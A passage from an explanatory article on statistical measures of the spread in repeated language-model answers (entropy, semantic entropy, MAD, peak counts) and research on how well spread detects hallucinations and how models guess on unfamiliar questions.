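The appropriate measure of spread depends on whether the answers to a question have an order. City names have no order, so two answers can only match or differ. For ordered answers such as populations and heights, the distance between them also matters. Population estimates of 41,000 and 41,300 are close, while 41,000 and 3 million are far apart.

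### Names and other unordered answers

Let *p̂*ₖ be the share of samples that give answer *k*. The top-answer share is the largest of these:

$$\hat p_{\max} = \max_k \hat p_k$$

The top-answer share does not depend on how the remaining samples are divided among the other answers. In the worked example of 50 draws, A appeared 35 times, B 7 times and eight other answers once each. If B had appeared in all 15 remaining draws, the top-answer share would still be 0.70.

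The number of distinct answers, *K*, gives an answer that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared 35 times. It can rise but never fall as the sample grows, so counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

Entropy, −Σ *p̂*ₖ ln *p̂*ₖ, uses every share. It is 1.15 nats for the original 50 draws and 0.61 if A and B divide them 35 to 15. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) points out that when there are only two answers, entropy falls as the top-answer share rises. With more answers, one question can have both a higher top-answer share and higher entropy than another. Suppose a question about a painter produces two names equally often, and a question about a composer produces one name 60% of the time and eight others 5% each. The composer question has the higher top-answer share (0.60 against 0.50) and the higher entropy (1.50 nats against 0.69). The top-answer share matters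 more to someone who intends to use the top answer, while entropy is more useful to someone who wants to know how far the model has narrowed down the possible answers.

The entropy of *n* samples cannot exceed ln *n*, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by ln *n* to make values from different sample sizes comparable. The resulting values all lie between 0 and 1, but they still aren't comparable across sample sizes. For a model that gives two answers with equal probability, the average result is about 0.36 with five samples and 0.17 with fifty. It is safer to use the same number of samples for every question.

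Ordinary entropy also treats different wordings as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to correct this. They apply the same formula to the total probability *p*(*c* | *x*) of each meaning *c*:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over strings and 0.33 over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no token probabilities. It merges replies that have the same meaning, then applies the ordinary entropy formula to each meaning's share of the samples.

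Any mistake in merging the answers affects the semantic entropy. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The software put these into separate groups, so the entropy was high although the replies didn't conflict. The software can also wrongly merge answers that differ. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a summary by the same Oxford research group, OATML, mentions a case in which it merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames.

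Even with perfect merging, entropy treats any two different answers as equally far apart. Similarity-weighted measures relax this. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of replies *i* and *j*, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for equivalent. One such measure is

$$H_s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose ten replies about someone's birthplace split equally between Lyon and neighbouring Villeurbanne, with a similarity of 0.8 between the two towns. Each reply then has an average similarity of 0.9 to the whole set, and the measure is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If the replies split equally between Lyon and Lima, with a similarity of 0, the measure would be ln 2, or 0.69. Plain entropy is 0.69 in both cases. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) proposes a measure of this type and proves that it equals count-based semantic entropy when every similarity is either 0 or 1.

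Kernel language entropy is a related but more elaborate measure. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as linking replies in a graph, weighting each link by whether entailment holds in both directions, one or neither, and computing an entropy from the whole graph. "Born in Lyon" and "born in France" therefore count as partly agreeing, as would the two BSkyB dates.

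The simplest alternative is the average distance between all pairs of replies:

$$U = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d(a_i, a_j)$$

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows that this average overstates uncertainty when only the wording varies, because two phrasings of one answer usually have a distance above zero. It recommends grouping equivalent replies and then measuring the distances between groups.

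All these measures depend on the choice of similarity. Austria and Australia are close in spelling and far apart on a map.

A distribution over names can be smooth only if we have a measure of how similar the names are. "Smooth" can then mean that answers similar to the most common one are also fairly common. Without such a measure, the names can go in any order on a chart's axis, and sorting them by frequency makes the bars descend steadily regardless of the model.

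### Numbers

For numerical answers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the median *x̃* has half the answers on each side. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the typical distance from it:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}_i \, |x_i - \tilde x|$$

Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, illustrate the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) with five made-up replies about the grams of protein in 100 g of chicken breast: 31, 29, 32, 30 and 280. The last is impossible, and it pulls the mean up to 80.4. The median is 31 and the MAD is 1, and both would stay the same if the outlier were 28,000. Outliers cannot move the median arbitrarily far unless they make up at least half the sample.

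Outliers this large occur in real samples. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, and drew 30 answers to each. Over 15 such questions, Llama 2 70B's median answer was off by 49% of the measured value on average, and its mean answer was off by more than 4,500 times the measured value. GPT-4 produced fewer absurd numbers, and its average errors were 100% for the median and 129% for the mean.

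The MAD has the units of the answers, so a spread in grams is not comparable with one in micrograms. Izzard and colleagues divide by the median to get a robust coefficient of variation:

$$CV_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}{|\tilde x|}$$

Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the answers follow a normal distribution. The ratio of this scaled MAD to the median is undefined when the median is zero, and it is misleading for quantities whose zero point is arbitrary. For example, answers to "In what year?" with a median of 1900 and a MAD of 50 years have a ratio of only 0.04.

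A quantile range is the gap between two chosen points in the sorted answers:

$$R = Q_{0.75} - Q_{0.25}$$

The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile includes more of the tails, but with 20 samples each end depends on one or two answers.

Neither the MAD nor a quantile range can distinguish one broad hump from two separate clusters. For that we need the number of peaks. With histogram counts *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, a peak is a bar taller than both its neighbours:

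$$M = \#\{\, b : h_b > h_{b-1} \text{ and } h_b > h_{b+1} \,\}$$

A run of equally tall bars counts as one bar, and the space beyond either end counts as a bar of zero height. The number of peaks does not reflect how wide they are, how far apart they are or how many answers each contains.

### Two towns with the same entropy

Suppose we ask a model 20 times for the population of each of two invented towns, and it never gives the same answer twice for either town.

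| Town | The 20 answers, sorted |
| --- | --- |
| Eldmouth | 38,200; 38,900; 39,400; 39,800; 40,100; 40,300; 40,500; 40,700; 40,800; 40,900; 41,100; 41,200; 41,300; 41,500; 41,700; 41,900; 42,200; 42,600; 43,100; 44,000 |
| Corrisby | 900; 1,800; 3,200; 4,500; 7,000; 9,500; 12,000; 18,000; 25,000; 36,000; 48,000; 60,000; 85,000; 120,000; 210,000; 340,000; 600,000; 950,000; 1,800,000; 3,000,000 |

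Any measure that only checks whether answers match gives the same result for both:

| Measure | Eldmouth | Corrisby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-answer share | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distinct answers | 20 | 20 |
| Exact-match entropy (ln 20) | 3.00 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Median | 41,000 | 42,000 |
| MAD | 800 | 39,500 |
| Robust coefficient of variation | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Middle half of the answers | 40,200 to 41,800 | 8,200 to 267,000 |
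| MAD of the natural logarithms | 0.019 | 1.70 |

The medians are also nearly equal, so reporting only the median would put both towns at about 40,000 people. Raising *e* to the MAD of the logarithms converts it to a factor. Half of Eldmouth's answers lie within 2% of their median, and half of Corrisby's lie within a factor of about 5.5 of theirs.

The logarithms matter because the ordinary MAD of a positive quantity can't exceed the median. At least half the answers lie between zero and the median, so they can't be further from the median than zero is. The robust coefficient therefore can't exceed 1.48, and Corrisby is already close to that limit. The MAD of the logarithms has no such limit, and it treats 20,000 against 40,000 as the same disagreement as 2 million against 4 million, which is usually what we want for populations, prices and distances. Logarithms don't work for quantities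 that can be zero or negative, and they make little sense for calendar years.

The rule for reading repeated answers contrasts a smooth peak with scatter. For positive quantities such as populations, the two terms can have exact meanings:

- **Smooth and peaked:** the answers form one peak, become less frequent on either side of it, and include many values close to it. As a working limit, half of them lie within 25% of the median, which is a MAD of the logarithms below 0.22.
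- **Chaotic:** the answers form several distant clusters, or they spread over orders of magnitude. As a working limit for the spread, the middle half covers more than a factor of ten.

By these limits, Eldmouth's answers are smooth and peaked, and Corrisby's are chaotic, with the middle half of them spanning a factor of 33. The limits are conventions, and many sets of answers will fall between them. A user should choose the limits before looking at the samples.

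### Bin widths and round numbers

A histogram is a poor substitute for the arithmetic because its shape depends on the width of its bins. If each bin covers a factor of ten, starting from 100, Corrisby's bars have heights of 1, 5, 7, 5 and 2, which form a smooth peak. Eldmouth's answers make twenty bars of height one with gaps between them when the bins are 100 people wide, and bars of 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 1 and 1 when the bins are 1,000 wide.

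A common rule of thumb from Freedman and Diaconis sets the bin width at twice the interquartile range divided by the cube root of *n*. For Eldmouth, it gives a sensible width of about 1,200 people. For the logarithms of Corrisby's answers, it gives bins that each span slightly more than a factor of ten, which produces a single peak. Counting peaks therefore can't identify chaotic answers unless we also measure their spread, so we need to check the scale on the axis even when the histogram looks smooth.

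Heaping on round numbers can make one peak look like several. The text that models learn from contains 40,000 far more often than 41,300, and models' estimates may well cluster on round values too. Suppose that 20 answers about a third town are 35,000 three times, 40,000 nine times, 45,000 six times and 50,000 twice. A histogram with bins 1,000 wide shows four separate spikes, but widening the bins to 5,000 and centring them on the round values merges the spikes into one peak.

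Heaping also distorts entropy. The exact-match entropy of these rounded answers is 1.24 nats, well below Eldmouth's 3.00, although their spread, measured by the MAD of their logarithms, is about six times as large. The best precaution is to make bins at least as wide as the rounding step and to put their edges midway between round numbers, so that 40,000 falls in the middle of a bin.

Small samples also produce peaks by chance. A bin that should contain four answers out of 20 will often contain two or six, so a second peak is convincing only if it persists when we draw more samples.

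### One mountain, two heights

Two peaks can also be very narrow and close together. A 2016 survey measured Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, at 1,611 metres, but some websites still give an older figure of 1,622. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, gave 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 metres 6 times in 500 samples at a temperature of 1. The token probabilities for the two figures were 99.3% and 0.7%, so we would expect three or four samples of the older figure, and six is within the range of chance.

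The second, outdated figure barely affects most measures. The top-answer share is 0.988 and the entropy is 0.065 nats. The MAD and the interquartile range are both zero; the MAD is always zero when more than half the answers are identical. A histogram with bins one metre wide shows two peaks, but one with 50-metre bins starting at 1,600 shows only one. A sample of 20 answers would not include the outdated figure about 79% of the time.

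The answers fit neither definition. The two heights differ by less than 1%, so the answers are not chaotic, and no sample gave 1,615 or any other nearby value, so they are not smooth. A model that had learned the height only approximately would presumably produce such values. Two exact figures with nothing between them suggest that the model learned both from its training data.

A small second peak can become the main one under a slightly different prompt. When the experimenter began the prompt with an irrelevant sentence about having $1,622 in a bank account, the probability of the outdated figure rose from 0.7% to 67.9%. The post's author argues that the sentence had this effect only because the model had already learned 1,622 as a plausible height, and expects that a balance of $100,000 would not have led the model to give the mountain's height as 100,000 metres.

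### How well spread predicts errors

Spread can help detect errors only if a model's answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right. Kuhn and colleagues tested this on four openly available base models from the OPT family, with between 2.7 and 30 billion parameters. They drew ten answers to each of about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which supplies a passage to read, and 8,000 from TriviaQA, which the model must answer from memory. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.66 and 0.79 for the number of distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

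Detection was best at a temperature of 0.5, not at the 1 needed to estimate the model's own probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on newer models and longer answers. They used six instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences and were given no supporting text. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy over strings scored 0.691, asking the model whether its own answer is true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. The count-based version of semantic entropy, which doesn't need token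 probabilities, did about as well as the full one.

They also applied the count-based version to GPT-4-written biographies of 21 minor public figures. They extracted 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, drew three new answers to every question and averaged the entropies. They asked about individual claims because replies to a question about a whole biography might cover different topics, such as family in one and career in another. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

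The 2023 and 2024 scores are not directly comparable. OATML reports that the 2024 paper changed the formula for estimating semantic entropy from token probabilities, with much better results, and fixed bugs that had lowered the earlier scores. OATML also describes about five samples as plenty for estimating semantic entropy, but that advice concerns ranking many questions by risk, not estimating the probabilities of the answers to a single question.

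Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their method does not detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

How much this matters depends heavily on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The paper's explanation is that models learn popular misconceptions from their training text and state them consistently. But Park and Cho reported an AUROC of about 0.88 on the same set with 16 samples from a Llama model. The two tests used different settings, and it isn't clear what explains such a large gap. A detection score from one study is therefore a poor guide to how well detection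 will work on another model, even with the same questions.

In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper for a student workshop at the ACL computational linguistics conference, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) put 130 prompts to commercial models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). They sampled five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most frequent as the model's answer. Their measure, answer instability, is the entropy of the final answers after simple matching, which counts 26 and 26.00 as the same.

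In 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, all five samples agreed, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99, 61.6% were wrong. Even when only one of the five samples differed, the reported accuracies imply that the majority answer was wrong slightly more than half the time. But 40 of the 101 errors occurred when all five samples agreed.

The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. There were few errors to detect for GPT-4o, so its interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77, and the measure may have done little better than chance on that model. By type of task, the AUROC was 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, 0.68 for mathematics problems and 0.96 for instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The 0.96 deserves some scepticism because, for those prompts, Arana and colleagues recorded as the "answer"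 whether each reply obeyed the instruction. Their measure therefore already contained a check of correctness that would not be available for an ordinary factual question.

They also conclude that answer instability performs about as well as semantic entropy. As they acknowledge, the version of semantic entropy they used on these tasks is functionally the same measure, so the result is little evidence of how the two compare on free text.

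Evidence on numerical answers is thinner. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026), models predicted properties of molecules three times each and stated how uncertain they were. Depending on the model and settings, the three predictions were identical for between 0.7% and 33% of the molecules. Adding the spread of the predictions to the stated uncertainty changed its rank correlation with the actual error by a median of 0.00 across 126 test conditions. It helped slightly in all 42 conditions that used ESOL, a dataset of the solubility of molecules in water. Three samples give a very rough estimate of spread, so a larger sample might have done better.

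### Fifty samples for every nutrient

Izzard and colleagues tested numerical answers on a much larger scale. They wanted to build a database of ingredients for meal-planning software, and used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with minimal reasoning and the temperature fixed at 1. For each of 30 ingredients, they asked for the amounts of 140 nutrients, nine yes-or-no facts (such as whether the ingredient is halal), a natural unit of quantity, the price, and the glycaemic index, which measures a food's effect on blood sugar. They made 50 separate calls for each of the resulting 4,560 items, and the model declined to answer in 28% of the 228,000 replies.

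They turned the spread of the remaining replies into a confidence score between 0 and 1, with a formula for each type of answer:

| Type of answer | Estimate | Confidence score | What a score of 0.90 requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Median | 1/(1 + *CV*) | Half the replies within about 7.5% of the median |
| Yes or no | Majority | 2*p* − 1 | 95% agreement |
| Choice from *k* options | Most frequent | (*p* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*) | 92.5% agreement when *k* is 4 |
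| Open answer | Most frequent | *p* | 90% agreement |

Here *p* is the top-answer share and *CV* is the robust coefficient of variation. The formulas for yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers subtract the agreement that random guessing would produce. The glycaemic index needs two scores multiplied together, one for whether the index applies (it doesn't for salt) and one for its value.

After 50 samples, 91.5% of the yes-or-no items scored at least 0.90, but only 52.4% of the nutrient amounts did. Among nutrient amounts, 63.1% reached that score for staple foods and 46.3% for uncommon ingredients. When asked for these amounts, the model declined in 46.9% of replies about uncommon ingredients, compared with 16.7% for staples.

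Agreement among the first few replies was often temporary. The researchers' production system stops sampling an item once its score reaches 0.90 with at least five usable replies, and it draws at most 20 replies, including unusable ones. Under that rule it would have accepted 2,937 items, but 21.1% of those had fallen below 0.90 by the fiftieth sample. For prices, the figure was 43.5%. Checking the spread after every reply makes an item more likely to pass by chance, so it would be safer to draw a few more samples before accepting it.

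To measure accuracy, Izzard and colleagues collected reference values by hand. The median of the samples had a median error of 31.9% on 948 nutrient amounts with a non-zero reference value. Repeated sampling reduced the error only a little. In a closely matching comparison, a typical single reply was off by 38.5%, the mean of the 50 samples by 34.8% and their median by 32.1%. Most of the error was evidently common to all the samples, so no form of averaging could remove it.

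The full system had a median error of 10.1%. It searched the web for items on which the samples disagreed, and checked that the parts of each nutrient added up to the whole, so that a food's fatty acids did not outweigh its total fat. The improvement was largest for vitamins, where the median error fell from 53.1% to 15.0%. For water, protein, fat, carbohydrate and fibre, the samples alone did slightly better, at 4.9% against 7.6%, probably because the model's estimates were already accurate and the adjustments moved them away from the reference. There was no clear difference on the yes-or-no facts, which the model mostly got right in a single reply.

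The 31.9% figure covers both items whose answers agreed closely and items whose answers varied widely, so it is not the error rate of answers that pass the confidence test. The comparison also does not separate the measures of spread from the web searches and consistency checks, so it does not show how much those measures contributed to the improvement to 10.1%. The result applies to one small model and 30 ingredients, and the hand-collected values for uncommon ingredients are mostly for familiar nutrients, which are the easiest to get right.

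## What the shape says about knowledge, and how models answer unfamiliar questions

The rule that scatter means an out-of-distribution query and a smooth peak means partial knowledge rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Repeated samples reflect the model's graded belief: the more strongly its training supports an answer, the more often that answer appears.
2. Partial knowledge favours answers near the truth, so the samples form a peak.
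3. Without relevant training, nothing constrains the answers, so they scatter.
4. The shape of the answers therefore separates partial knowledge from no knowledge.

The conclusion follows if the other statements are true. Each has a sensible argument behind it, but partial knowledge produces a peak only for certain kinds of question, and experiments on neural networks contradict the idea that nothing constrains the answers to unfamiliar questions.

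### Samples as a record of belief

The best reason to treat samples as a record of belief is that pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Kalai and colleagues derive a check from this that a well-trained base model should pass. They take every output to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, and define δ as the gap between how often the model's own samples fall in that group and how often real training text does. If the model's samples fall there 60% of the time and real text only 50%, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so training should already have done it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under such a rescaling, which is zero once training has reached a minimum.

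A small δ means that the model's probabilities closely reflect its training text, which can be wrong about the world. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the distribution of what people report from the distribution of what happens. Suppose nine in ten web pages give one date for a battle and the rest give another. A model that learned the text well will give the minority date in about one draw in ten, with full confidence each time. The 10% measures how often people write that date, which may have little to do with how likely it is to be right. The 0.7% probability that GPT-4o gave to the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere probably arose in a similar way.

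The form of the question also matters. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that when language models rank two entities by a quantity such as length, they often don't use their numerical knowledge and tend to favour the better-known entity. Sampled answers to "Which river is longer?" may therefore reflect the rivers' fame more than the lengths the model learned.

Neither problem is serious when a base model answers a direct factual question at temperature 1, provided that its training sources mostly agree.

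### When partial knowledge makes a peak

Populations are a good example of the rule. A model may have read that a town has a railway station, two primary schools and a weekly market. These facts don't give the population, but a hamlet of 100 people would be unlikely to have all three, and a city of 300,000 would have far more than two schools. Such clues make very low and very high values less likely, which leaves a peak in the middle.

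Another of Kalai and colleagues' examples shows how much depends on the type of answer. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The replies dated it to 2002, 2005 and 2007, all within six years of the true date, 2001. The three titles were all wrong, and there is no obvious sense in which a wrong title is close to the right one. (Each reply came from a different model, so the three are not samples from one distribution.)

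Birthdays are a harder case because they have an order but follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues define an arbitrary fact as one whose correct answer is drawn uniformly at random from the possible answers, independently of all other facts. A doctorate finished in 2001 suggests a birth year in the 1970s but gives no information about the day of the year. A model that can answer many other questions about a person might still have to guess the birthday. If its guesses were uniform over 365 days, 50 draws would contain about 47 different dates, just as they would for an invented person.

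A model can have partial knowledge of a birthday, but that knowledge doesn't usually produce a smooth peak:

- If training left only "autumn", the answers would spread evenly over about 91 days.
- If it left only "the 14th", they would form twelve spikes, a month apart.
- If it left two conflicting dates, they would form two spikes.

This model of arbitrary facts gives the exact form of Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors. With at least 99% probability,

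$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here *sr* is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, |*E*| is 364. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so an *sr* of 0.20 implies an error rate of at least 0.18 if δ is zero. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The paper also gives an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above *sr*, so the bound is nearly the best possible for large *N*.

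Systematic facts, such as the sum of two numbers, lie at the other extreme. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors on these, because a rule covers cases that never appeared in training. Town populations are in between. No rule gives the exact figure, but other facts about a town narrow it down, as the argument for a peak requires.

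Even for questions about quantities, partial knowledge can produce several modes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined how seven models order cities by population and other items by half-life, and described each model's judgements as a mixture of complete rankings. A well-informed model should need only one ranking, but DeepSeek-R1 14B needed several for the cities. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, was third in two of these rankings, with weights of 29% and 12%, but 41st in the one with the most weight.

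On half-lives, four of the models needed several rankings to describe their answers, and three needed only one. The paper suggests that the four had partial knowledge and varied between several orders, while the three had none and defaulted to a single uninformative ranking. This reverses the rule, but it is only an interpretation, and a single ranking can also reflect real knowledge. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for half-lives and one for city populations, and its ranking of cities may well reflect real knowledge. Counting rankings cannot distinguish the two explanations.

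### Strange inputs and the best constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards one constant prediction. This is more orderly than the widespread belief that neural networks behave erratically on strange inputs, a belief that fits the claim that answers scatter without relevant training.

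That constant was usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input at all. If ℒ is the loss and *y*₁, …, *y*_N are the training labels, the best constant guess is

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For a classifier, *f*\* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. For a network that predicts one number and is trained with squared error, it is the average training value. For a network that predicts both a mean and a standard deviation, it is the mean and standard deviation of the training values.

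The experiments covered eight datasets, all but one of them images. The strange inputs were either artificial, such as blurred faces, or natural, such as sketches shown to a network trained on photographs. To measure strangeness, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Its average score is 0.5 if it cannot tell them apart and 1 if it always can. The researchers then measured how far the network's outputs were from the best constant guess. That distance generally fell as strangeness rose, for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

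The proposed mechanism is fairly simple. Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signal φ(*x*) by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a vector of biases *b*, which is the same for every input:

$$W\phi(x) + b$$

Training adapts the weights to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that aligns poorly with those patterns, so *W*φ(*x*) is smaller than usual. The signal weakens further with each layer, and by the last few layers the biases largely determine the output.

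Kang and colleagues checked each step on handwritten digits and small photographs. Rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs shrank the signal in the later layers. They also calculated what a network would output if the signal near its end were zero, leaving only the biases, and the result closely matched the best constant guess. Networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger ones for stranger inputs, so outputs shrinking towards zero cannot be the whole explanation.

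They found two exceptions. The first was adversarial inputs, which an attacker computes to make a network fail. These moved a digit classifier's outputs further from the constant and produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits, perhaps because the attack aligns them with the weights. The second was a network that estimated age from faces. Speckled noise also raised its internal signals, and it predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So even a very strange input can trigger something the network learned.

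The evidence on text comes from only one small model, which classified Amazon reviews. For the unfamiliar inputs, the researchers kept only reviews that the model got wrong, and that selection may have favoured outputs close to the constant.

Samples from a constant guess can still look scattered. On unfamiliar inputs, a classifier trained on ten equally common classes falls back on 10% for each, so its samples spread over all ten labels. A network that predicts ages falls back on a broad hump around the average age in its training data. In both cases the shape comes from the training labels and is much the same for every sufficiently unfamiliar input. The samples look scattered when the labels have no order and are about equally common.

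The constant also depends on what training rewards. In one test, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the score for each action, where naming the right class earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored its input would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points by naming any particular class, so its best action would be to abstain. The trained networks abstained more often as noise increased, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, however strange the input.

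### What fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

Language models differ from these networks because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that already knows many of the answers. In their 2024 study, Kang and colleagues argue that this changes where the default comes from. When a fine-tuning example concerns something the base model knows, the model can learn to produce the right answer. When it concerns something unfamiliar, the model cannot easily connect the question to its answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among such examples:

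$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the training target for example *i*. This is again the best constant guess, but the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. The prediction is that the model will give this same guess for any unfamiliar question it is asked later.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an openly available model from 2023, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They changed only how they treated the unfamiliar examples.

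| Fine-tuning | Answers as test questions became less familiar |
| --- | --- |
| Multiple choice; correct letters evenly spread over A to D | Approached 25% for each letter |
| Multiple choice; unfamiliar examples all had B or C as the answer, half each | Approached 50% B and 50% C |
| Trivia; true answers for all examples | More wrong answers |
| Trivia; "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar examples | More "I don't know" |
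| Reinforcement learning; a wrong answer and an abstention both cost 3 points | More random guesses |
| Reinforcement learning; a wrong answer cost 3 points, an abstention nothing | More abstentions |

A control experiment supports their explanation. They fine-tuned another model on the same number of "I don't know" targets, but assigned them to trivia questions at random. This model used the phrase equally often regardless of how familiar the test question was, so the effect depended on linking the phrase to unfamiliar questions.

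The results for reinforcement learning follow from the scores. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four letters earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. The same pattern appeared in reward models, which grade other models' answers. Reward models whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers gave high grades to unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones.

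The model that split its guesses between B and C is a serious problem for the rule. The split came entirely from its fine-tuning data. Someone who sampled its answers to an unfamiliar question would see only B and C and might wrongly conclude that the model had ruled out A and D.

The study has clear limits. Llama 2 7B is small and old, and each version was trained for a single task. The trivia results sort replies only into right, wrong and "I don't know", so we can't tell from them whether a model would repeat the same wrong answer when asked one question many times. Kang and colleagues also leave open how models answer partly familiar questions, where evidence on the rule is most needed. There appears to be no direct replication on a model from 2025 or 2026.

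### Evidence from newer models

In the closest recent study, *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on things that don't exist. They recombined pieces of real names into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens. They asked the models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

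The models differed widely in how often they abstained. When asked about dates for a sample of invented events, conferences and other named entities, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 33%, and Gemma 3 12B answered 77%. The rate also depended on what the question asked. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B failed to abstain 5% of the time when asked whether the entity existed, but 56% of the time when asked for a date. Fifty draws about an invented conference might therefore produce fifty refusals from one model and fifty dates from another. Jung and Gonen did not measure whether the dates would agree.

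Models sometimes give nearly the same answer to every unfamiliar question. *What can LLM tell us about cities?* (2024) describes a model that answered "50" for 176 of 245 cities and "5" for another 54 when asked for a statistic it evidently did not know. Someone who looked at only one city might have taken "50" for a confident estimate. But the paper also reports results that fit the rule. The model's answers were stable for COVID-19, where it predicted well, and varied much more for mining, where it predicted poorly.

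When the answer is a name, a model's wrong answers can also either vary widely or repeat. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) looked at ChatGPT's wrong answers to questions from three datasets. On two of them, about 80% of the wrong answers were distinct, but on the third only 13% were, because the model kept repeating the same few names. About 40% to 70% of the wrong names belonged to someone or something better known than the correct answer. For example, a model asked who directed a film may wrongly name a more famous director.

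The internal mechanism may also partly carry over to language models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier work in which names common in the training data produced larger internal signals than rare ones. In its own tests of LLaMA-3-8B, 94% of the answers about the least popular subjects were errors that did not draw on anything the model associated with the subject, compared with 34% for the most popular. A weak signal from the name would explain that difference, but these figures alone do not establish that it is the cause.

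*Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that when models had to predict the values of an unknown function without any data, their predictions often formed structured patterns instead of scattered points, and the patterns differed between models. But when the experimenters named the type of function and supplied two known points, a model gave sensible predictions for inputs as large as 10,000, far outside the range of those points. So a model does not fall back on a default answer for an unfamiliar number if it can work out the answer.

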